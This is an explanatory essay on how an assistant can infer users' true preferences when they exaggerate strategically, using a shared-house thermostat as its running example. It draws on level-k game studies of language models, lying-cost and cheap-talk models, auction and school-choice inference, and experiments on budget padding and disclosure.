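How far ahead people think may also depend on what they believe about the assistant, but the evidence is mixed. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among several battlefields. People hardly changed their strategies when language models joined the competition. However, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found in a paid laboratory experiment that people expect rationality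 from such opponents in a guessing game.

### Can language models judge how far ahead others think?

An assistant built on a language model would have to estimate levels itself. Zhang and Sarkar's August 2026 study is the most direct test of that ability. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on four games that meet their condition.

- In a modified version of Arad and Rubinstein's game, players ask for 50 to 70 and receive it. They get 24 more for asking for exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 more for exactly one less.
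- In the all-pay auction, players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and the loser pays too.
- In the Nash demand game, players demand shares of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower demand earns 80 per cent of its value and the other earns nothing.
- In the ring game, five players each ask for an amount from 1 to 20, with bonuses for undercutting one neighbour by exactly 3 or exceeding the other by exactly 7. The correct answers run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model that simply kept subtracting three would go wrong at level 4.

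The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, and the correct reply was always one level above the opponent's. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level; in another, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. Those moves contained random errors, and the table shows results for the condition with the fewest errors. Each range runs from the worst model to the best. The last column shows how often a level-1 opponent makes the move that defines its level, calculated from the formula that generated the past moves.

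| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when inferring it | Level-1 opponent's moves that fit its level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 96% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 84% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 67% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 41% |

The models did well when told the level. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every range in that column, but it usually stopped just one level short and rarely got an individual step wrong. If answers one level off are counted as correct, all four models score above 80 per cent in every game. Sonnet's errors began at about the point where the prompts switched from describing the opponent in words to naming its level, so the change of wording may be partly responsible.

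The models were less accurate when they had to infer the level, and the drop was largest in the games with the noisiest records. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar count an answer as correct only if it is the best reply to an opponent who never makes mistakes, but the records contain mistakes, and a good player should allow for them. Against a level-1 opponent in the Nash demand game, the answer scored as correct is 18, which would earn about 5.9 on average against moves like those in the record. A demand of 15 would earn about 10.5. In the auction, the most profitable bid against a level-1 opponent is 3, one level above the answer scored as correct. This may be why the models' accuracy in the auction rises to between 77.5 and 89.5 per cent when errors of one level are allowed. In the Nash demand game, no model scores above 6 per cent even when such errors are allowed.

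Zhang and Sarkar also found that the models overthought against non-strategic opponents. The models identified the opponent correctly in their written reasoning, but their actions were several levels too deep. This result depends on the anchor, which is the behavior assumed of a level-0 player. In prompts that described a level-0 opponent, the opponent took one particular action, such as never bidding. In the record of a level-0 opponent's moves, the moves were random, but the answer scored as correct stayed the same. In the auction, that answer is a bid of 1, which earns about 0.64 on average against random bids. A bid of 10 earns about 1.45, the most any bid can. The scoring counts it as ten steps of reasoning, although it takes only one step from the right anchor. An assistant with the wrong anchor could misread its users in the same way.

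The models were more accurate when their written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about them. Sonnet was right in 40 per cent of these trials and 19 per cent of the others, while DeepSeek was right in 21 per cent and 10 per cent. This doesn't prove that the reasoning improved accuracy, because the models may have reasoned this way more often in easier trials. Overall, the experiment suggests that a discounting assistant would find it easy to calculate what users at each level would report but hard to work out which level a user is at, even with 30 observations and known payoffs.

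### Do language models overestimate people?

If a language model overestimates how strategic people are, an assistant built on it will divide by too much and pull everyone towards 20. Several studies suggest that models do this. Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models from 2024 the instructions of classic guessing-game experiments, along with descriptions of the opponents. All except a small Llama model guessed lower than humans had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, which describes the published version of the study, reports that there were 16 experiments and that the models often lost by playing "too smart". The published version included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

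Teo puts the models' average guess in this study at about 18, compared with 37 for people. When the goal is to guess two-thirds of the average, 18 makes sense only if the player expects an average of about 27. Against people who average 37, the best guess is about 25. The models correctly chose higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists, but they overestimated how many steps ahead their opponents would think.

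Other results point the opposite way. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that model-based players in a guessing game reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below the human results. Alekseenko and colleagues mention a study in which models were less sophisticated than people in a money-request game. In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, the models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped than people's. Dagaev and colleagues found that people won those tournaments by reasoning to an intermediate depth, and that reasoning further gave no clear advantage. These studies mostly measure how models play, which is only indirect evidence of what the models believe about others.

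A model may also be slow to correct a bad first estimate. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a game where players repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common fund. People's contributions usually decline as they learn what the others do, but the models' contributions held steady or rose. Teo concludes that a model's size fixes its level and that the model does not revise its beliefs during the game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also found that models were more rigid than people and slower to respond to change. The Qwen models are small and now old, so current models may well perform better. Still, results differ so much between models and games that a developer would do better to estimate levels from data about the assistant's own users than to rely on the model's estimate for people in general.

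### What if a user thinks further ahead than the assistant's model allows?

Any level-k assistant has a highest level it can recognise. If it considers only levels 0 and 1, a level-2 housemate can predict its correction and exploit it. She asks for 47, and the assistant infers that she wants 29. If the other two housemates are at level 1, the temperature goes to 22.67 instead of 20.67. The assistant could add level 2 to its model, but that would give her a reason to move to level 3.

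In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2026), Alon, Barnby and colleagues propose a way to deal with users who reason more deeply than an assistant can model, without understanding them. Their method, ℵ-IPOMDP, extends a standard framework for agents that hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. In that framework, an agent can model only those who reason less deeply than itself, because modeling a deeper reasoner would require it to contain a complete model of itself. It can still notice when what it observes doesn't fit anyone it can model.

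Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a bargaining game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes that some senders make random offers, while others care about their own share and will raise a low offer if the receiver refuses it. A deeper-thinking sender exploits this belief by opening with a generous offer. A self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that her offers are random. Because refusing a random sender achieves nothing, the receiver then accepts whatever she offers. She then cuts her offers sharply and keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected her to.

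The new method gives the receiver two checks. The first compares the pattern of offers with the patterns each known kind of sender would produce. A sender who claims to be random but keeps repeating the same low offer fails this check. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what it should have earned from each kind of sender. If no known kind passes both checks, the receiver stops trying to work out what the sender wants and refuses every later offer. This hurts the receiver too, but it gives a sender who can foresee it a reason to avoid failing the checks.

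In one simulated setting, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still pretended to be random, but she had to vary her offers and give more away to avoid setting off the alarm. The method also raised false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver lost money by cutting off senders whose offers really were random, and no single setting was best against every kind of sender. The alarm also cannot distinguish a deceiver from an innocent person whom the receiver's model describes badly.

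A thermostat assistant could use the same idea. Suppose it divides distances by three and raises an alarm if it infers an ideal above 25. The limit is 25 because nobody in the house has ever chosen a higher temperature when alone. The third housemate's request for 47 would set off the alarm. If she knows about the alarm, she can ask for 35 instead. The assistant then infers an ideal of exactly 25, and the temperature goes to 21.33. She still gains from her extra step of reasoning, but only a third as much as before.

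The assistant also needs a response to the alarm. Turning the heating off would correspond to refusing every offer, but it would punish two housemates who did nothing to set off the alarm. A milder response is to use the middle of the three inferred ideal temperatures instead of their average. The temperature would then be 21 however far she exaggerated, so she would do better to stay below the alarm's threshold, as long as the assistant would actually carry out its threat.

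The assistant would still raise some false alarms. A new level-1 housemate who wants 26 would ask for 38, and the assistant would correctly infer her ideal but still raise the alarm. If it increased the threshold to 27 to accommodate her, the third housemate could ask for 41.

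## How can an assistant infer preferences by solving for equilibrium?

A level-k assistant has to guess how many steps ahead each user thinks, and a user who thinks one step further can exploit the guess. An assistant can avoid this guess by assuming that everyone correctly expects what the others will do. It then solves for the equilibrium strategies and uses them to infer each user's ideal from their report.

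Inferring preferences is harder for an assistant that acts on what it infers than for an economist who studies past auctions. The economist can use the records to infer what bidders were willing to pay, and the bidders have no reason to mind because the sales are over. But the assistant's users will choose their reports to influence its inference, so it has to treat its own method of inference as one of the strategies in the game.

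### Inferring what bidders would pay

The calculation that inferred an ideal of 23 from a request for 29 treated the assistant as an outsider to the game. It worked backward from the third housemate's request to the ideal that would make that request her best response in the game she believed she was playing. This required knowing what she expected the others to request.

An analyst rarely knows what people expected. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed how to do without that knowledge in one important case, the first-price sealed-bid auction. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Someone who bids all that the item is worth to her makes no profit even if she wins, so people bid less than that. The analyst sees the bids and wants to infer how much the item is worth to each bidder.

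Suppose that a bidder values the item at v and bids p against n − 1 others. Let G(p) be the share of all bids that fall below p, and g(p) the density of bids around p. If the others bid independently, she wins with probability G(p)ⁿ⁻¹, and her expected profit is (v − p)G(p)ⁿ⁻¹. A slightly higher bid wins more often but earns less each time. At her best bid the two effects cancel, which gives

v = p + G(p)/((n − 1)g(p)).

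If bidders are in equilibrium, their expectations are correct, so the chance of winning that a bidder had in mind matches the frequencies in the records. The analyst can therefore estimate G and g from past bids instead of asking her what she expected. Suppose there are two bidders per auction and past bids are spread evenly from £0 to £50. For a bid of £30, G is 0.6 and g is 0.02 per pound, so the bidder's value is 30 + 0.6/0.02 = £60. If the same bids had come from auctions with three bidders, her value would be £45, because bidders underbid by less when they face more competition.

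Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong prove that if each bidder knows her own value and values are independent, the bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of values, whatever its shape. Their procedure first estimates G and g from the bids and uses them to calculate a value for each bid. It then estimates the distribution of those values. They also show that no other method can guarantee a faster rate of convergence to the true distribution as the data accumulate.

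The inversion works because a higher value always leads to a higher bid. When estimated from a limited number of auctions, however, the formula can assign a lower value to a higher bid. *Monotonicity-Constrained Nonparametric Estimation and Inference for First-Price Auctions* (Ma, Marmer and colleagues, 2019) constrains the estimator so that higher bids always imply higher values, and proves that this makes its estimates less variable in large samples.

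The formula also assumes that bidders maximise expected profit. A cautious bidder, who would rather accept a small profit than risk losing the item, bids closer to her value than the formula predicts, so the analyst will overestimate her value.

### Inferring which schools families want

A ranking reveals less than a numerical bid, which the formula turns into a single value. *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) studied how families in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ranked schools. Like several other districts, Cambridge used an assignment system that gave families a reason to misreport their preferences.

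The reason is easiest to see under Immediate Acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism. Each school first fills its places with children who ranked it first, and considers second choices only if places remain. Suppose that a family values a popular school at 10, a decent school at 7 and a school with spare places at 0. It has a 20 per cent chance of getting into the popular school if it ranks that school first, and a 90 per cent chance of getting into the decent school if it ranks that one first. If it misses out, it ends up at the school with spare places. Ranking the popular school first is therefore worth 2 on average and ranking the decent school first is worth 6.3, so the family ranks the decent school first even though it prefers the popular one.

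An analyst who knows the chances but not the values can infer from the ranking only that 90 per cent of the decent school's value exceeds 20 per cent of the popular school's. This means the popular school is worth less than 4.5 times as much as the decent one. The analyst cannot recover the 10 and the 7, or even tell which school the family prefers.

More evidence narrows the range. If the popular school expands and the chance of getting in rises to 70 per cent, a family with the same values will rank it first, which shows that it is worth at least 1.29 times as much to them as the decent one. Agarwal and Somaini prove that enough variation in admission chances identifies the distribution of preferences without assuming anything about its shape. A factor that shifts how much families like a school can serve the same purpose. Distance from home is a natural candidate, since two otherwise similar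 families may live at different distances from the same school.

They estimate that 83 per cent of students got the school they ranked first but only 72 per cent got the school they most wanted, because students avoided ranking competitive schools. Taking the rankings at face value would therefore overstate how well the system worked.

Agarwal and Somaini then compared Immediate Acceptance with Deferred Acceptance, a system under which students can safely rank schools honestly. If families chose their rankings optimally, the average student was slightly better off under Immediate Acceptance, by the equivalent of living 0.08 miles (about 130 metres) closer to school. This advantage shrinks if families misjudged their chances, and becomes a disadvantage if they ranked schools honestly. Agarwal and Somaini find evidence that families in Cambridge behaved strategically, but this doesn't show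 that every family found its best response.

### When the assistant is part of the game

If the school district started assigning places according to the preferences it inferred, families would rank schools to influence the inference. A method estimated from the old rankings would then no longer fit the new ones.

The same thing happens in the shared house, where each correction gives the housemates a reason to exaggerate more. The process never settles if the dial has no limits, because they lose nothing by exaggerating more. Economists have therefore studied what happens when misreporting has a cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) mentions three sources of this cost: the risk of an audit and a penalty, the effort of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying.

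In the simplest model, all users want to push the assistant's estimate in the same direction. For example, a landlord might pay each housemate a monthly heating allowance that rises with the assistant's estimate of that housemate's ideal temperature. Even a housemate who likes 18 degrees then wants the assistant to think he likes it warmer. For now, we can ignore the effect of the reports on the temperature itself.

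A housemate gains b pounds for each degree the assistant's estimate of her ideal temperature rises. Reporting r when her ideal is θ costs her c(r − θ)²/2 pounds, perhaps because the landlord sometimes compares reports with the temperatures people set when alone and fines larger discrepancies more heavily. The assistant receives none of this money and aims only to estimate her ideal accurately.

Let β be the number of degrees by which the estimate rises when the report rises by one. The housemate chooses r to maximise

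bβr − c(r − θ)²/2.

One more degree brings her bβ pounds and costs her c(r − θ). She stops where these are equal, so

r = θ + βb/c.

Every user exaggerates by βb/c, whatever her ideal. If the assistant knows b/c, it can subtract this amount and recover θ exactly. Because the amount is constant, the assistant's estimate rises by one degree for each degree in the report, so β must be 1. In equilibrium, everyone exaggerates by b/c and the assistant subtracts the same amount.

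With b = £6 and c = £1, the three housemates ask for 24, 27 and 29 degrees. The assistant subtracts six from each and correctly infers 18, 21 and 23. Each housemate pays b²/(2c) = £18 in expected fines and receives the same allowance as if everyone had been honest and the assistant had believed them.

No housemate gains by being the only one to stop exaggerating. If the third housemate honestly asked for 23, the assistant would infer 17, and she would save £18 in fines but lose £36 of allowance. Kartik finds the same problem in a more general model, where a sender wants to seem a higher type than he is and a receiver must act on his report. The receiver expects inflated claims and marks them down, so she is not systematically deceived, and a sender who told the truth would seem lower than he is.

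A heavier penalty makes the housemates better off because they exaggerate less. If c doubles to £2, each inflates by only three degrees and loses £9 instead of £18, even though the fine for any given lie is larger.

The assistant also no longer needs to know how far ahead the housemates think, as long as they are not honest. A level-1 housemate expects the assistant to believe her, so she adds six degrees. A level-2 housemate expects the assistant to subtract six, but a fixed subtraction does not change what she gains from one more degree, so she also adds six, as do housemates at every higher level.

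The model assumes a dial without limits. Kartik's model has a highest possible type, and he proves that it is then impossible to recover everyone's type from their claims, however large the penalty for lying, because people near the top run out of higher claims to make.

Users' doubt about whether the assistant will discount what they say can discourage exaggeration as a fine would. Kartik shows that if the receiver is credulous with probability q, the sender behaves as if lying carried a penalty with weight q/(1 − q). This applies to users who want a particular outcome, such as the housemates choosing a temperature. The third housemate might ask for 47 if she were sure that the assistant would correct it, but she has to consider what the house would be like if it didn't. A one-in-five chance that the assistant is credulous gives the penalty a weight of a quarter, and an even chance gives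 it a weight of one.

### When some users exaggerate more than others

So far b/c has been the same for everyone. In a real house, one person might need the money more, another might feel worse about lying, and a third might not believe the landlord checks. We can call a housemate's own value of b/c her willingness to exaggerate, w. She now reports θ + βw, and the assistant knows how w varies among people but not her value.

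Suppose that ideals average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of three, as in the earlier calculation of level probabilities, and that w is independent of them and averages six degrees, also with a standard deviation of three. In units of three degrees, both have a variance of 1.

The assistant's best linear estimate comes from a regression of ideals on reports. The weight on the report is the covariance of θ and r divided by the variance of r. The covariance is 1, because w is independent of θ, and the variance of r is 1 + β². In equilibrium, the weight that the housemates expect must equal the weight that is best for the assistant given how they respond, so

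β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β − 1 = 0.

The solution is β ≈ 0.68. The mean squared error is the part of the variance in ideals that the reports don't explain, 1 − 1/(1 + β²), which equals 1 − β, or about 0.32. The assistant is typically off by about 1.7 degrees, compared with three degrees without any reports.

A developer who knows some users' ideals could reach the same weight by trial and error. If the assistant starts with a weight of 1, the housemates' response makes 0.5 the best weight. Their response to 0.5 makes 0.8 the best weight, and further rounds give 0.61, then 0.73, and so on towards 0.68. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses the same equation and describes a designer who keeps re-estimating a rule like this until it stops changing. It also shows that a designer who could commit to a somewhat lower weight would make smaller errors.

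The assistant now has difficulty because people with different ideals can make the same report. A housemate with an ideal of 23 and an average w of 6 asks for 27.1. Someone with an ideal of 21 and a w of 9 also asks for 27.1, as does someone with an ideal of 25 and a w of 3. The assistant estimates 22 for all three, which is too low for the housemates with ideals of 23 and 25 and too high for the one with an ideal of 21.

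The assistant can subtract an exaggeration of any size if it knows the size. When everyone had a w of 6, they all inflated by six degrees and the assistant made no error. Now they inflate by only about four degrees on average, because the assistant gives their reports less weight, yet the assistant makes substantial errors, so the amount of exaggeration is not the cause.

An assistant can sometimes recover people's ideals even when they exaggerate by different amounts. It could do so in the original thermostat example, where the housemates shifted their reports by four degrees down, two up and six up, because each person's ideal determined how far they exaggerated, so each report fitted only one ideal. Here, people with the same ideal differ in their willingness to exaggerate, and the assistant sees only one number that depends on both traits.

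*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) makes the same distinction for scores such as credit ratings. A borrower can spread her spending over several cards to use less of the limit on each one, but this doesn't make her any less likely to default. A lender could correct for this exactly if all borrowers could do it equally easily, but if some find it easier than others, the lender cannot tell a reliable borrower who has done little to improve her score from a less reliable one who has done a lot.

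### What the uncertainty does to companies, tests and websites

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia developed a model of this kind in 2000 to study company earnings. A manager sees the true earnings and publishes a report that may be biased, and investors set the share price after reading it. Investors don't know how much the manager stands to gain from a high price. According to Nguyen's (2015) summary in *Reporting Bias*, the market therefore cannot adjust perfectly for the bias. Investors can remove the average bias, but the rest acts as noise, so the price responds less to the report than it would if they knew the manager's motives.

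Reducing this uncertainty also increases exaggeration. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) notes that when investors know more about managers' incentives to misreport, managers bias their reports more, because the share price reacts more strongly to those reports. Similarly, if the assistant learned each housemate's w exactly, the weight on reports would rise from 0.68 to 1 and the average exaggeration from about four degrees to six, but the errors would vanish. A developer who judged the assistant by how much its users exaggerated would wrongly conclude that it had got worse.

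Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, generalise the idea. They distinguish a person's natural action, what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, from her gaming ability, which determines how easily she can take a higher action. In the house, the natural action is an honest report and gaming ability corresponds to w. When the incentive to take higher actions grows, observers learn more from behaviour about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

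The thermostat model shows how large this effect can be. If the landlord doubles the allowance per degree, everyone's w doubles and the equation becomes 4β³ + β − 1 = 0, which gives a weight of exactly 0.5. The typical error rises from 1.7 degrees to 2.1. Reports explain 68 per cent of the variation in ideals and 32 per cent of the variation in willingness to exaggerate at the original stakes, but 50 per cent of each at the doubled stakes. The assistant therefore learns more about who is inclined to exaggerate and less about the ideals it is trying to infer.

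Frankel and Kartik also find that people's actions can become less informative to an existing observer when a new observer sees them too. If the housemates' reports were also used to decide who got the warmest bedroom, each housemate would have more to gain from a high report, and the assistant's estimates for the thermostat would become less accurate. A company that lets several systems read the same requests could run into this problem without changing the assistant.

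The inference also depends on whether users who are more prone to exaggerate also want more. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik suggest that school preparation and coaching for a test probably go together, since both are easier for better-off families. Among online sellers the relation may be negative, because a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. The calculation above assumed no relation between how much users want and how prone they are to exaggerate, and an assistant would need evidence for that assumption.

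### What the assistant has to know

The assistant can work back from reports to ideals only if people with different ideals send different reports. This fails when people with different ideals all report the same end of the scale. It also fails when people differ in how willing they are to exaggerate and the assistant can't observe that difference, because two people with different ideals can then send the same report. In this second case the assistant can still make a useful estimate, but it can't recover each person's ideal.

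This method also requires a single equilibrium, or some way of knowing which one the users are in. The lying-cost model with independent traits has exactly one linear equilibrium, as Ball proves for a more general version with several kinds of evidence. But he also constructs equilibria with nonlinear strategies. He considers them unrealistic, although the receiver would prefer some of them if people's ability to distort varies enough.

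Several linear equilibria can exist when people with high ideals exaggerate less than others. Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with a correlation of −0.99 between ideals and willingness to exaggerate, where the spread in willingness is 24 per cent of the spread in ideals. Solving their equation for this case gives three possible weights, about 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8. The weights exceed 1 because users with low ideals inflate most, which bunches the reports together, so the assistant has to stretch the differences to recover the ideals. A greater weight encourages more exaggeration, which bunches the reports further and justifies the greater weight.

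The assistant's accuracy differs greatly across the three equilibria. Its mean squared error is less than 1 per cent of the variance in ideals at the lowest weight, about 8 per cent at the middle one and about 62 per cent at the highest. The users and their costs are the same in all three, so the assistant could know those costs perfectly and still not know which weight its users expect.

Mistaken beliefs about costs are a more ordinary danger. In the house where everyone has the same b/c, suppose the assistant thinks b/c is six degrees when it is really four. The housemates ask for 22, 25 and 27, and the assistant infers that they want 16, 19 and 21. If it set the thermostat to the average, the temperature would be 18.67 instead of 20.67. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors, because all three inferences are two degrees too low.

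The assistant can't detect the mistake from the three reports alone, because people who liked the house two degrees cooler and exaggerated by six would have sent the same reports. Data from many households could reveal it. If the assistant knows from other evidence that ideals average 20, and reports average 24, people inflate by four degrees on average. If willingness is unrelated to ideals, any spread in the reports beyond the spread in ideals comes from differences in how much people exaggerate.

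Some evidence suggests that estimating people's costs is worthwhile. Ball describes a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated the parameters of a model similar to his and used them to design a decision rule that accounted for manipulation. This rule outperformed one trained without considering manipulation. Such a rule also requires commitment, so the experiment does not directly test an assistant that simply solves for equilibrium, but it shows that researchers can measure people's costs well enough to improve decisions.

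Finally, the assistant has to know which game its users are playing, and the evidence may not be enough to tell. Level-k reasoning can explain why the senders in Cai and Wang's experiment revealed so much, but Kartik points out that the result is also consistent with a cost of lying. The two explanations can require very different corrections. For a request of 29 degrees, dividing the distance from 20 by three and subtracting six degrees both give 23. For a request of 14, the first method gives 18 and the second gives 8.

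## What happens once users expect to be discounted?

Suppose the housemates learn that the assistant discounts their requests, dividing each one's distance from 20 by some number d before averaging. Each request then moves the thermostat by only 1/(3d) of its distance from 20, so a housemate who wants to get her way has to request a temperature 3d times as far from 20 as the one she wants. In a household of n people, the factor is nd.

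Each time the assistant adjusts its discount to match the housemates' exaggeration, they exaggerate three times as much, so the factor grows from 3 to 9 to 27, as it did across levels in level-k reasoning. By the third step, the housemate who wants 23 asks for 101. An assistant that knows which step the housemates have reached can always undo their latest exaggeration. In an equilibrium, however, its discount must still be right when the housemates expect it. If n housemates expect the assistant to divide by d, they multiply by nd, so the discount is right only if d = nd, which requires n = 1. Someone who lives alone has no reason to exaggerate, because the assistant is already aiming for what she wants.

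A cleverer formula would not help, because no equilibrium reveals everyone's ideal if users can misreport without penalty. Suppose some method did recover every ideal exactly, whatever form the reports took. A housemate who wants 21 could then send the report that someone who wants 23 would send, and the assistant would count her as 23. She expects the assistant to count the other two as 40 in total, so she expects the false report to produce the temperature she wants, (40 + 23)/3 = 21. She would therefore send it, and the method would no longer recover her ideal.

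### Where the escalation stops

Limits on the dial stop the requested numbers from growing, but they hide information, as they did with a credulous assistant. On a dial from 15 to 25, housemates who expect the assistant to divide by three ask for 15, 25 and 25. The assistant can learn from these requests only that one person wants the house cooler than 20 and two want it warmer.

Users' reluctance to lie can stop the escalation while keeping their reports informative. Suppose a housemate minds misreporting by three degrees as much as she minds a temperature one degree from her ideal, and that how much she minds each grows with the square of the distance. If the assistant takes requests at face value, her best response is to double her distance from 20. If it halves every requested distance from 20, her best response is still to double hers, because she would mind a larger lie more than she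 would value the resulting change in temperature. The housemates ask for 16, 22 and 26, and the assistant correctly infers that they want 18, 21 and 23.

If users minded lying a third as much, they would triple their distances and the assistant would divide by three. The equilibrium factor grows without limit as users' aversion to lying approaches zero. The assistant also has to know how much users mind lying, and they all have to mind it equally, as in the simplest lying-cost model.

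If users face no penalty for lying, they can still communicate, but only in coarse terms. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), using a model in which an expert advises a decision-maker with slightly different aims. Suppose the expert knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The decision-maker wants to match it, and the expert wants a decision 10 points higher. In the most informative equilibrium, the expert reveals only whether the number is above or below 30, and the decision-maker chooses the middle of that range, which is 65 for "above" and 15 for "below". An expert whose number is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so experts with higher numbers prefer to say "above" and those with lower numbers prefer to say "below".

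The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. Suppose the housemates' ideal temperatures are equally likely to fall anywhere from 15 to 25, and each housemate can say only "warmer" or "cooler" than 20. The assistant counts "warmer" as 22.5 and "cooler" as 17.5. The housemate who wants 21 would like to count as 23, so "warmer" suits him better than "cooler", and he has no reason to lie.

If the assistant added a third option, "much warmer", for people who want more than 22, it would count "warmer" as 21 and "much warmer" as 23.5. The housemate who wants 21 would then say "much warmer", and so would many others, until the two messages meant the same thing. Some finer distinctions survive among people who want almost exactly 20, since they have little to exaggerate. But even in the most informative equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is above about 20.5 sends the same message. With ten housemates,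 the cut-off falls to about 20.1.

Kohei Kawamura's *A Model of Public Consultation* (2011) models a public authority that consults citizens and wants to maximise their total welfare. As the number of citizens grows, each has more reason to exaggerate, and what they can credibly say gets closer to a simple yes or no.

Users can still convey much of what they want with only the words "warmer" and "cooler". In the thermostat example, those two words account for 75 per cent of the variance in users' ideal temperatures, compared with 82 per cent in the most informative equilibrium. If ideals follow a bell curve instead, the two words account for 64 per cent. With the three housemates, the assistant would set 20.83 degrees, close to the correct 20.67. However, there is always another equilibrium in which users say anything at all and the assistant ignores them, and the theory does not guarantee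 that a household will avoid it.

### Do people inflate what they expect others to discount?

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew on interviews with American officials to describe how government agencies padded their budget requests because they expected cuts, while reviewers made cuts because they expected padding. An agency that padded too much could lose the reviewers' confidence and suffer for it in later years. This penalty for lying may explain why requests did not grow without limit.

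Two years later, Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky fitted simple formulas to the budgets of 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. In most cases, an agency asked for a roughly constant percentage of its previous appropriation, and Congress granted a roughly constant percentage of the request. One would expect this pattern if padding and cutting had settled into an equilibrium, but also if agencies honestly wanted to grow and Congress honestly wanted to spend less, so the figures cannot show how much padding there was.

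Interviews inside companies give more direct evidence of padding. About 80 per cent of the managers whom Mohamed Onsi interviewed for a 1973 study admitted bargaining for slack, the accountants' term for the excess in a budget. But managers also like slack because it makes their targets easier to meet, so they might pad their budgets even if nobody cut them.

Exaggeration can persist even if it deceives no one. In a 1989 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, managers who care about today's share price raise current earnings at the expense of more valuable future earnings, for example by cutting worthwhile investment. Investors expect this and correct for it, so the share price is not too high. But a manager who stopped would look worse than he was, because investors would still mark his earnings down. The same happens to a housemate who alone stops exaggerating in the lying-cost model, except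 that the cost of exaggerating there is fines rather than lost investment. Stein's model is theoretical and does not show how common the behaviour is.

Chan, Li and Suen (2005) make a related argument about schools in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*. A school knows how many of its students are good, but employers see only the grades. In the model, the school cares more about the wages of its good students than those of its mediocre ones. Suppose 60 per cent of students are good in a strong year and 40 per cent in a weak one, a quarter of years are strong, and the school gives good students three times the weight of mediocre ones. The paper's formula then implies that in a quarter of weak years the school awards as many A grades as in a strong year.

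Employers allow for this. When they see many As, they estimate a six-in-seven chance that an A student is good, and they pay accordingly. The school gains nothing from inflating grades in weak years because, in its own weighting, its good students lose exactly as much as its mediocre students gain. In strong years it loses, because employers doubt grades that its students deserve. Chan and colleagues conclude that schools would be better off if they could commit to honest grading.

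The most direct experimental evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

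Disclosure therefore added about $4 to the advice. Guessers also increased their markdown, but by less than $3. They earned less than guessers who had received no warning, while their advisers earned more.

The result fits the theory that people exaggerate more when they expect others to discount what they say. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore also suggest that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned. Both explanations predict higher advice after disclosure, and either could apply when an assistant announces that it discounts requests. The experiment also shows that people can discount too little even when they know the other party's incentive, so discounting may not increase as much as exaggeration does.

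### What the assistant gains from commitment

An assistant may do better if it binds itself in advance to react less to reports. The benefit appears in the lying-cost model where housemates differ in their willingness to exaggerate. There, the assistant's estimate of a housemate's ideal rises by β degrees for each degree in her report, and she exaggerates in proportion to β. With the variances of ideals and of willingness to exaggerate both set to 1, and the average exaggeration subtracted, the mean squared error is

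(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term arises because the assistant reacts too little to real differences in ideals. The second is the noise from differences in how much housemates exaggerate. It contains β⁴ because a higher weight makes them exaggerate more and makes the assistant react more to each exaggeration.

An assistant without commitment takes the amount of exaggeration as given when it chooses its weight, which leads to the equilibrium weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. An assistant with commitment can take into account that a lower weight will reduce exaggeration. It chooses β to minimise the whole expression, which gives

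2β³ + β − 1 = 0.

The solution is about 0.59, and the error is about 0.29. In the house, where the standard deviation of ideals is three degrees, the typical error falls from 1.7 degrees to 1.6. The housemates gain too, since each pays about a quarter less in expected fines, which are proportional to β², while the average allowance stays the same.

Frankel and Kartik explain why some reduction in the weight must help. At 0.68, the assistant is already making the best use of the reports it receives, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm, but it makes the reports more informative, and this gain is larger than the harm. They prove that the best committed weight is below every positive equilibrium weight, including when willingness to exaggerate is correlated with ideals.

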